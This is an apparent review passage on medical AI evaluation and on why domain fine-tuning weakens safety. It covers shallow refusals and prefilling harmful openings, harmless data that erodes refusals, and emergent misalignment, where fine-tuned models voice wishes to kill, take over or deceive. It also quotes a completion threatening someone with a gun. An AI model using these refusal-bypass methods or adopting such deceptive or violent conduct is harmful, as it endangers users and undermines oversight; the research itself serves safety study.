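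The answer format could make the models look better or worse. In an asthma case that the researchers wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. But on the four original emergencies, rewritten as a patient might describe them, free answers underestimated urgency 50% of the time, compared with 21% for lettered answers. Every free answer counted as an error told the patient to seek care the same day, which was scored as less urgent than emergency care. Many free answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if they found certain signs, and a single-message test cannot show what the patient would do next.

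A forced-choice test can therefore misjudge a model's advice even before a real user is involved. These findings do not replicate the Oxford trial, because the studies behind them involved no patients. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that research on symptom assessment relied mainly on people's own reports of their views and use of chatbots.

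### Work that resembles a doctor's

Exams also leave out much of what doctors do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, tested ten models and three groups of Chinese general practitioners in three ways. On multiple-choice questions, the models generally beat the doctors. On written cases, where a panel of doctors graded the diagnosis and treatment, the best model was about as good as doctors with less than five years' experience, and the other nine were worse. But the models explained health matters to patients better than even the most experienced doctors did.

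The models did worst at questioning a simulated patient. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 55.2 out of 100, lower than the least experienced doctors. With a patient who had abdominal pain, it did not explore how bad the pain was, whether it spread, or what made it better or worse. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest scores on both the exam and the written cases, but the researchers excluded it from this test because it so often failed to follow the instructions.

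One of the ten models, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, had medical training. It invented a stage or grade for a disease in only 1 of 43 cases, compared with 16 for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size. But it overlooked accompanying conditions or complications in 31 of 45 cases, more than any other model and eight more than Qwen. It did a little better than Qwen on the multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge, but an exam score would not have revealed that it fabricated less or omitted more.

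Omissions are also the main danger in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark has 100 cases based on questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm each would do. A model could lose points for recommending something harmful or for leaving out something important.

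The current version of the study covers 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Depending on the system, following the advice as given could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports a highest rate of 22.2% for an earlier version, which tested 31 models.

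These percentages probably overstate the danger. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it, and a doctor reading the advice might supply what was missing. All the systems did worse on the variants, even though the right recommendations had not changed. The same weakness appeared in the headache conversations, which involved real users.

The clinical tools made fewer errors than the best general models, the reverse of the HealthBench result. This may be because such tools are meant for questions similar to those a doctor asks a specialist. A developer who relied on either result alone could easily choose the wrong system.

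Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians planned treatment for these cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but many left out good recommendations the model had given them, and they still did worse than leading models alone. Those who used it averaged fewer than two exchanges per case. Lack of medical knowledge cannot fully explain why people discard good advice, since trained doctors discarded it too.

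### Comparing knowledge scores with safety scores

In October 2026 the University of Virginia publicised a more direct comparison of medical knowledge and safety. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions that test fairness, privacy, truthfulness, resistance to manipulation, and the ability to handle misspellings and everyday language. All 16 models tested did better on ordinary medical questions than on MedGuard.

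*Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 11 models, gives some of the scores. GPT-4 scored 0.84 on MedQA and 0.73 on MedGuard. Meditron-70B, a medical model, had the largest gap, scoring 0.52 and 0.25. Both medical models scored zero on questions that asked for details about an identifiable patient, where the right response was "I don't know".

The size of these gaps means little by itself, because harder questions or stricter marking alone can lower a model's score on MedGuard. For example, the test of racial equity requires the same prediction when only the patient's race changes, so a model can fail through random variation in its answers as well as through bias. Many of the other questions are MedQA questions in Chinese, Spanish or everyday language, which test whether a model can still use its knowledge as much as whether it behaves well.

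The order of the models is more informative and partly supports the knowledge view. GPT-4 had the highest score on both tests, and larger models were generally safer. But Meditron-70B was no safer than an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant, despite its size and medical training. This shows that neither size nor specialisation is a substitute for checking behaviour. It does not show that medical training made Meditron less safe, because Meditron was built on the older Llama 2.

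### What a developer can learn from a score

A knowledge score is most useful when it is low, because a model that cannot recognise a blood clot in the lung from a complete description is unlikely to recognise it from a patient's vague one.

Once a model's test score is high, raising it further may do little for users. The Oxford models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of the full scenarios. If medical training had raised this to 100% and improved the participants' results in proportion, the participants' rate would have risen from 34.5% to about 36%. A developer who measured only diagnosis would not have known that the models had much more room to improve in judging what the patient should do.

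A higher score also cannot show whether adaptation changed how the model treats people. In the SafeTune experiments, the credit-risk model became better at judging loans but gave discriminatory reasons more often. The Oxford trial did not test the effect of adaptation, because none of its three models had been adapted to medicine. To learn how domain training affected users, a developer would have to give the starting model and the adapted one to similar groups of people, set them the same problems, and compare their decisions.

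## Why harmless domain data can change a model's behaviour

Most of the data that weakened refusals in adapted models contained nothing harmful. One model refused far fewer harmful requests after training on consultations between patients and doctors, which do not teach a model to help with crimes such as burglary. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true. They have to account for why the damage varies so much between models, since training on code hardly affected one assistant but removed most of another's refusals.

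### Forgetting

The simplest explanation is that training alters the weights that produced the old behaviour, and nothing in the new data restores it. Supervised fine-tuning lowers a loss computed only from the new examples. If none of them contains a refusal, the model can stop refusing without any increase in that loss.

However, a lack of reward does not push a weight anywhere. Training moves the weights a small step, of size η, against the gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would change with each weight. To a first approximation, one step on new examples changes the loss on the old behaviour by

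ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_new · ∇L_old)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding the results. If the total is positive, the step improves the old behaviour, and if it is negative, the step damages it. If the total is zero, the gradients are at right angles and the old behaviour stays the same. Forgetting therefore happens only when the new task and the old behaviour require opposing changes to shared weights, and the term "forgetting" does not explain why they do.

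A model can also keep knowledge that its fine-tuning data doesn't cover. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on questions it could already answer. Afterwards, it still correctly answered 95.8% of questions about other well-known facts that were not in the training data. But those questions had the same form as the training questions. Refusing to help with a crime is much less like answering a question about a hotel booking, so fine-tuning on bookings may weaken refusals more than it weakens factual recall.

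General forgetting should also damage a model's other abilities. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on small sets of legal, cybersecurity and engineering questions, then attacked it with three methods that search for wording that breaks refusals. The attacks' average success rate rose from 18.8% to 21.7% after legal or cybersecurity training and to 20.0% after engineering training, while the MMLU knowledge score stayed within 0.2 points of its starting level. The model had not forgotten things in general, but it had also lost little safety. The percentages are consistent with 80 requests per method, in which case legal training added seven successful attacks out of 240.

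### Refusals that depend on the first words

Refusals may be easy to lose because safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, it began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers showed how much a response depends on its opening by writing the opening for the model. The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When its responses had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Harmful openings had the opposite effect on the assistant version, which complied with 42.1% of requests when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

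The chance of a harmful response is a product:

P(harmful response) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a harmful opening from 70% to 1% but leaves the chance of continuing harmfully after such an opening at 90%. Harmful responses fall from 63% to 0.9%, and the model looks safe. If domain training then raises the chance of a harmful opening to 30%, harmful responses climb back to 27%. Domain examples could plausibly cause this increase, because nearly all of them begin by answering the question.

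Ordinary safety training gives the model little reason to learn more than how to begin a refusal. People who write example refusals don't write part of a harmful answer, such as a bomb recipe, and then decline to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores responses the model writes itself, and a model that refuses from the first word almost never writes a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

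To test whether changes to the opening cause the loss of safety, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two assistants on harmless tasks, once with ordinary SFT and once with a version that held back changes to the first five tokens. The restricted version multiplies the gradient for each token by

w = 2σ(β(log p_start − log p_now))

Here p_start and p_now are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model give to the training token, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At first the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1. The researchers set β at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has tripled a token's probability, w is 0.2 where β is 2 and about 0.95 where β is 0.1. The model therefore learns much less about how to begin a response than about how to continue it.

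The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful response:

| Starting model | Harmless task | Before | After ordinary SFT | After restricted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summarising dialogues | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Writing database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Summarising dialogues | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
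| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Writing database queries | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | School mathematics | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

For Llama, protecting the opening prevented most of the loss. The model learned to summarise and write queries almost as well as before, though its mathematics score was 37.4% rather than 41.7%. The restriction also slightly limited changes to later tokens, so the test does not perfectly isolate the effect of the opening.

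Gemma's results are harder to explain. Its refusals were as formulaic as Llama's, with 96.7% beginning "I am unable", but ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected them, so shallow refusals can evidently survive it.

Qi and colleagues also tried to deepen the safety training by training Llama on 256 examples in which a response starts to give harmful instructions and then breaks off to refuse. When they again supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model complied with 2.8% of requests instead of 42.1%. It also lost less safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data, which is further evidence that shallow safety training contributes to the loss.

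More recent work suggests that "shallow" is a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference tuning suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Standard DPO still had some effect well beyond the opening, with average suppression of 3.3 between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 9.0 for a version that trained the model in stages. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that researchers can detect a harmful response, even deep into it, by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reading the model's internal state at that point. By the Codex paper's test, a model that continues the response despite this signal is closer to misaligned than incompetent.

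The account explains refusals much better than it explains other behaviour. For example, the first few words of an email do not determine whether it will later mention the user's medical appointment.

### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

The equation for a single training step suggests that some harmless examples do more damage than others. If a harmless example's gradient resembles that of a harmful example, training on the harmless one should also make harmful answers more likely.

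He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to search the Alpaca dataset. They computed each example's gradient, g, from the first ten tokens of its answer and gave it a score:

score = g · g_harm − g · g_safe

Here g_harm is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The results are averages over five runs:

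| Training examples | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Alpaca, lowest scores | 3.8 |
| Alpaca, random | 13.0 |
| Alpaca, lists | 39.4 |
| Alpaca, random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5 |
| Alpaca, mathematics | 56.3 |
| Explicitly harmful requests and answers | 65.8 |
| Alpaca, highest scores | 66.5 |

The most persuasive result comes from the rewritten lists. The researchers kept the same questions and changed only the format of the answers, for example by putting "1." at the start, but harmful responses rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This also fits the account of shallow alignment, since a model that has learned to start with "1." is less likely to start with "I'm sorry".

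Another of their experiments is difficult to explain by forgetting alone. They trained on either 100 school mathematics problems with high scores or 100 with low scores. Accuracy at mathematics rose from 18.4% to 21.0% with the high-scoring problems and to 19.2% with the low-scoring ones, while harmful responses reached 53.4% and 19.4% respectively. If learning mathematics were enough to explain the lost refusals, the two sets should have led to similar rates of harmful responses. The 19.4% figure varied a lot between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

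Similarity to harmful data did not, on its own, reliably predict which examples would make the model more harmful. When the researchers left g_safe out of the score, training on the Alpaca examples least similar to harmful ones led to more harmful responses (53.1%) than training on the most similar examples (46.6%). Random Alpaca examples also had a slightly negative similarity to harmful ones, about −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. According to the equation, training on them should have made harmful responses slightly less likely, but the rate rose from 0% to 13.0%.

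The mathematics findings also conflict with other experiments. In the SafeTune comparison, mathematics did the least harm of any subject, and Qi and colleagues found only 3.3% harmful responses after training the same Llama assistant on the same collection of problems. Their different set of harmful requests seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the model was trained on 100 examples five times, and they note that smaller batches tend to make the damage worse. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from the subject of the data alone.

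Pandey and colleagues looked for simpler warning signs in six datasets. Attacks succeeded more often after training on data with longer responses (correlation 0.71) or more toxic ones (0.70), and less often when the responses had a more varied vocabulary (−0.71). But two of the six datasets were deliberately harmful, and one of those had by far the longest examples, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of harmful content.

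### Drifting towards safety-relevant weights

The single-step equation describes only the start of training, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update can begin at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and later turn towards them.

A model with only two weights shows how. Let u be a weight that helps with the domain task and s one that controls refusals. Both start at zero, where the model refuses everything it should. The losses are:

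Domain loss = ½(u − 1)² + ½(s − u)²

Safety loss = 50s²

The first part of the domain loss is lowest when u is 1. The second part is lowest when s equals u, so the task goes best if the two weights move together. At the start, the gradient of the domain loss is −1 for u and exactly 0 for s. The first step therefore changes u and leaves s alone. But now s no longer equals u, and the next step pulls s after it. With steps of size 0.1, training proceeds as follows:

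| Step | u | s | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.344 | 0.074 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.215 | 2.3 |

A developer who checked only the first step would conclude that the training was safe.

For a model with any number of weights, the movement after a short training time t is approximately

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

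Here g is the gradient at the start, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. In the example, the first term moves only u, and the second moves s by t²/2. The safety loss depends on the square of s, so it grows with the fourth power of t, and doubling a short training time multiplies the increase by about 16.

Springer and colleagues state a general version of this result with three conditions. A few directions in weight space must account for nearly all the model's sensitivity on safety, the first update must be almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the domain loss must bend the training path towards them with a strength of at least γ. They conclude that, under these conditions, safety deteriorates at least in proportion to γ²t⁴ early in training, where t is training time, and they call this deterioration "structurally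 inevitable".

That conclusion depends on the bending, which they did not measure because doing so for a real model takes too much computation. If the second part of the domain loss in the example were ½s² instead of ½(s − u)², s would never move.

The proof also has a gap. It allows for an error proportional to t³, which is larger than the predicted t⁴ damage when t is small and could cancel it. The proof as written therefore does not establish the fourth-power law, though the law may still be true. The law does hold early on in the two-weight example, where the safety loss has no such error.

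Springer and colleagues also argue that protecting a fixed set of directions will fail, because the sensitive directions rotate during training. In the example, these directions don't change, so holding s at zero throughout training would work there. The researchers accept that a defence might succeed if it tracked the directions as they moved.

Their experiments test the theory only indirectly. They fine-tuned a small Qwen assistant and a small Llama assistant on seven datasets, then measured how far each model's weights had moved along the sensitive directions. When they updated all the weights, this measure was generally higher for data that did more harm. When they used LoRA, it did not reliably indicate how much harm the data did. The measure also compares only the start and end of training, so it cannot show whether the weights' path curved towards the sensitive directions or went straight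 there.

Curvature might explain why random Alpaca examples did harm despite pointing slightly away from harmful ones, but neither group tested this. For now, the geometric account is a possible explanation that hasn't been shown to be the usual one. A simpler check is whether random changes of the same size do as much damage.

### New facts

Developers often use domain data because it contains facts the model has not learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning such facts makes a model give false answers about things it had already learned.

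The researchers used a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, and short questions such as who founded an organisation. To find out which questions the model could answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then made training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

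The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become less accurate on other questions. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of questions about well-known facts correctly at the earlier point but only 55.8% at the end.

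A simple equation fits the results closely:

Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the facts are unknown, accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

Gudibande and colleagues shared the common explanation that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess, because every training example rewards an answer whether or not the model had any basis for it. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with two other possibilities, that the model runs out of capacity to store facts or that new facts interfere with old ones it represents similarly.

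Researchers taught models invented facts about things that had either plausible names, such as "Bergadena", a fictional city in Greece, or random strings of characters as names. Learning about Bergadena led to errors about real cities such as Milan, and the damage from plausible names grew sharply with the number of facts. Facts about randomly named things did almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. Guessing or limited capacity should have caused errors in both cases, so interference is the better explanation.

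A training penalty prevented most of the damage. Ordinary training on a mixture of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other well-known facts by about 15 points from its peak. When the model was penalised for moving away from the predictions of a lightly trained copy of itself, the drop was about 2 points, and it learned nearly as many new facts.

Interference could be a particular problem in medicine or law, where a new drug or statute often has a name much like an existing one, but the experiments did not use such data. They also counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, so guessing may still explain why models give confident answers about things they never knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that supports this: fine-tuned models' answers to unfamiliar questions imitate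 the answers in the unfamiliar training examples, and so will probably sound certain if those examples do.

### When the data teaches bad conduct

Some domain data looks routine but contains examples of bad conduct. Public code has security flaws, and past loan decisions can include discriminatory reasoning. A model trained on such data may copy this conduct in the same domain. It may also start behaving badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

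In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also changed its answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. About 20% of its responses were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

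Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Another language model scored the completions, and a run counted as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the other.

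The effect appeared in 28% of runs on the open-weight models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, showed it in both runs. The researchers then trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly misaligned.

They also saved copies during training to see whether stopping early would help. A copy counted as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant:

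| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned at the end | 28% of runs | 12 of 12 models |
| Average progress at the last safe copy | 93.0% | 38.6% |
| Avoidable with at least 90% progress | 5 of 7 cases | 0 of 11 cases |

One medical model had no safe copy and is missing from the last two rows. The progress figures are on different scales, because the researchers measured skill at writing insecure code for the code models and the fall in training loss for the medical models, but the contrast is still large. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so there was a good point to stop training, whereas there was no such point with medical advice.

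Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the training data being close to the test. Several of the unfinished sentences concern harm and human safety, so a model that has learned to endanger patients will tend to do badly on them. This makes the medical result less surprising than the code result, and perhaps less "emergent". On TruthfulQA, which is further from the training data, only 7 of the 12 medical models got worse, and stopping early avoided the problem in 4 of the 6 cases with a safe copy.

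For a real medical assistant, the sensible remedy is to remove reckless advice from the training data, since a developer would not want the model to keep 90% of its skill at giving such advice. Early stopping is more useful when the data that teaches the bad behaviour also teaches something worth learning.

Explanations based on lost refusals do not fit emergent misalignment well. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, the insecure copy still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure copy. But its accuracy on a test of deception was 26.9%, compared with 50.0% for the secure copy. The researchers suggest that some models learn a general trait, such as deceiving the user, and that insecure code is one result of it. In one run with a DeepSeek base model, truthfulness fell almost in step as the model learned to write insecure code, as this explanation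 would predict.

In smaller models, bad advice can weaken refusals as well. Springer and colleagues rated the harmfulness of responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Updating all of the small Llama assistant's weights on bad medical advice raised its score from 1.11 to 3.65, while 100 mathematics problems raised it only to 1.38. The gap between the two datasets was much smaller for Qwen, whose score rose from 1.24 to 3.86 with bad medical advice and to 3.42 with mathematics.

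Stopping early may also leave some of the damage hidden. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B instructions meant to bring out bad behaviour, such as to be malicious. Between 43% and 48% of its answers were then misaligned, close to the 52% to 53% for the fully trained copy and well above the 21% to 27% for the copy trained on secure code. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed much closer to its own secure-code copy. A developer who relies on early stopping should therefore also test the model with hostile instructions.

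## What supervised and preference-based training each do to behaviour

How a model changes depends on both its training data and the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. For example, a model learns different things from a doctor's answer about chest pain when the answer is an example to copy than when it is the better of two answers in a comparison.

### Learning from examples

For a prompt x and an example response y, the SFT loss is

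L_SFT = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t in the response, y_<t is the tokens before it, and p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to y_t. The sum covers every token in the response. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training concentrates on tokens to which the model had given low probability.

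SFT gives a model examples of what to say but not of what to avoid. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making the example's token more likely makes the others less likely. But training lowers the probability of each alternative roughly in proportion to its current value, whether or not it would have been a good choice. Suppose the doctor's answer begins with "Call", as in "Call an ambulance", and the model gives equal probabilities to "Phone", which leads to the same advice, and "Take", which leads to advice to take an antacid. SFT lowers both probabilities by about the same amount.

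The loss also gives every token the same weight, so a list number counts as much as the name of a drug.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference data includes a worse response as well as a better one, so it also shows the model what not to say. A reward model like InstructGPT's learns from these comparisons by lowering the loss

L_RM = −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other one, and r_φ is the score from a reward model with weights φ. The logistic function σ turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a judge would prefer y_w. If y_w scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on this gap, so the reward model learns which response is better but not whether either is good.

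PPO then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the average value, over the model's own responses, of

r_φ(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability of the whole response under the model in training, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the responses of the model in training, is the KL divergence, which measures how far that model has moved from the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. With β at 0.1, a response that scores 2 and has become 20 times as likely as under the reference model counts as 2 − 0.3 = 1.7.

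Because the model writes the responses itself, this signal covers the model's own mistakes. But the KL penalty is computed only on the prompts in the training set. If those prompts are questions about car repair, the penalty does not measure whether the model still refuses to help with a burglary.

GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model.

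### DPO and ORPO

DPO needs no new responses from the model. It uses the log-ratio from the PPO penalty, written here as ρ, for each of the two responses in a comparison:

ρ_w = log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x))

ρ_l = log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

L_DPO = −log σ(βρ_w − βρ_l)

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The table works through two possible outcomes of training, with β at 0.1. The last two columns give each response's probability as a multiple of what it was before training:

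| | ρ_w | ρ_l | Margin | Loss | Preferred response | Other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome A | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| Outcome B | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

DPO's loss is the same for both outcomes, although the preferred response has become much less likely in B. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, and the preferred response's probability fell by less than the rejected one's. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the loss does not control which ones.

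*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and regards it as benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, but they may not be. In its experiments with one-word responses, when the two responses in a pair were similar in meaning, the words that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. Training a model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another could therefore make it more likely to comply. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the effect extends to test data, where both preferred and rejected responses became less likely on average after DPO.

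ORPO addresses this problem by adding the comparison to the SFT loss:

L_ORPO = −log p_θ(y_w | x) − λ log σ(log(o(y_w) / o(y_l)))

Here o is the odds of a response, p/(1 − p), and λ sets the weight of the comparison. ORPO needs no reference model. Its first term is the SFT loss for the preferred response, which falls by 2 in outcome A and rises by 1 in outcome B. The ORPO loss is therefore lower in A, whereas the DPO loss is the same in both outcomes.

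### Carrying preferences into a new field

A hospital or a law firm may have plenty of documents but no judgements of which answers are better, and might hope that preferences from another field will carry over. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this with SFT and five preference methods: PPO, GRPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, which labels single responses as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two. They trained the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B on one domain and tested them on another, using three pairs of domains:

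- summaries of Reddit posts, then summaries of news articles
- answers to engineering questions, then answers to cooking questions
- responses to requests about cybercrime, then to requests about violence

GPT-5-nano compared each summary or answer with one written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred Llama's summary. The middle columns show results for Llama trained only on Reddit data, with each preference method applied after SFT. The last column shows results for Llama trained on synthetic data about news, described below.

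| Method | Reddit data, tested on Reddit (%) | Reddit data, tested on news (%) | Synthetic news data, tested on news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 82.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 80.2 |

Some of what the model learned from Reddit users' preferences carried over to news. DPO and GRPO both raised the news score by more than 20 points over SFT alone, while ORPO did not raise it. Karouzos and colleagues call DPO brittle because its news score was 31.8 points below its Reddit score, compared with only 3.8 points for GRPO. But a developer who needs news summaries would get almost the same quality from either, and DPO's gap is wide mainly because it did so well on Reddit. The gap can also shrink because a model got worse on Reddit. PPO scored higher on news (59.7%) than on Reddit (44.3%), but its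 Reddit score was 15 points below that of the SFT model it started from.

The data made a larger difference than the method. To make synthetic preferences, the researchers had a larger model answer prompts from the new domain and treated its answers as better than the originals. This raised the five methods' news scores by 20 to 47 points and left them within five points of each other. SFT on the larger model's answers did best, so the preference comparisons added nothing here.

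To test whether the improvement came from the larger model writing better summaries, the researchers also had it summarise Reddit posts. For SFT, replacing the human Reddit data with synthetic Reddit data raised the news score from 36.1% to 44.2%, and using synthetic news data instead raised it to 83.4%. For DPO, the same changes raised the score from 58.1% to 62.9% and then to 78.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from using data in the right domain. A tenth of the synthetic news data worked about as well as all of it.

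These scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measured. The synthetic comparisons taught the model that a language model's summary is better than the original human one, and in the test, another language model chose between the trained model's summary and a human one.

Such tests can also reward answers in the wrong style for the domain. In the cooking test, a model trained on engineers' preferences answered that vegetables under a roasting turkey soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires, while the base model answered that they flavour the gravy. The judge rated engineering-style answers as helpful. When the researchers told it to penalise answers in the wrong style for cooks, the score of the DPO model trained on engineering fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, and the score of the DPO model trained on synthetic cooking data rose from 75.5%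 to 79.0%.

Safety gains from SFT on cybercrime transferred poorly to requests about violence. After this training, the models responded safely to between 39% and 42% of those requests, compared with 32.9% for Llama and 48.2% for Olmo beforehand. With synthetic data about violence, most methods exceeded 95% for Llama. However, the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

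A preference stage can damage what SFT has taught. In one case, SFT on synthetic data brought Olmo to 95.6% on violence, but adding DPO on the same data cut the score to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept the score above 95%. Likelihood displacement could explain the difference between DPO and ORPO, but the researchers did not measure it.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also found that DPO weakened refusals, and traced some of the variation to pretraining. It compared models whose pretraining had ended with either safety-related text or ordinary web text. After SFT, both refused harmful requests about equally often, but DPO weakened refusals less in the model that had seen the safety text. A developer who tests only after SFT could therefore miss a weakness that appears during DPO.

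### The loss of variety

Synthetic preferences also made the summaries more alike. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama summarise each of 500 articles 16 times, then measured how much each article's summaries differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit summaries and 0.24 after DPO. With synthetic news data, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for DPO, KTO and ORPO, but only to 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO.

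Summaries of unrelated articles also became alike. About 10% of the synthetic-data models' summaries followed one template, which opened with "The article discusses" and then gave what "the author" argued or advised. The larger model used this template at nearly the same rate, while human summaries used it about 0.2% of the time. The judge's scores did not reflect this similarity because each summary was fluent on its own.

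Uniform answers might be useful in customer support, but a student model copies its teacher's faults as readily as its phrasing. If a teacher tends to agree with patients who blame their dinner for chest pain, using its answers as the preferred examples in training will make the student agree with such patients more consistently.

### Six objectives on the same questions

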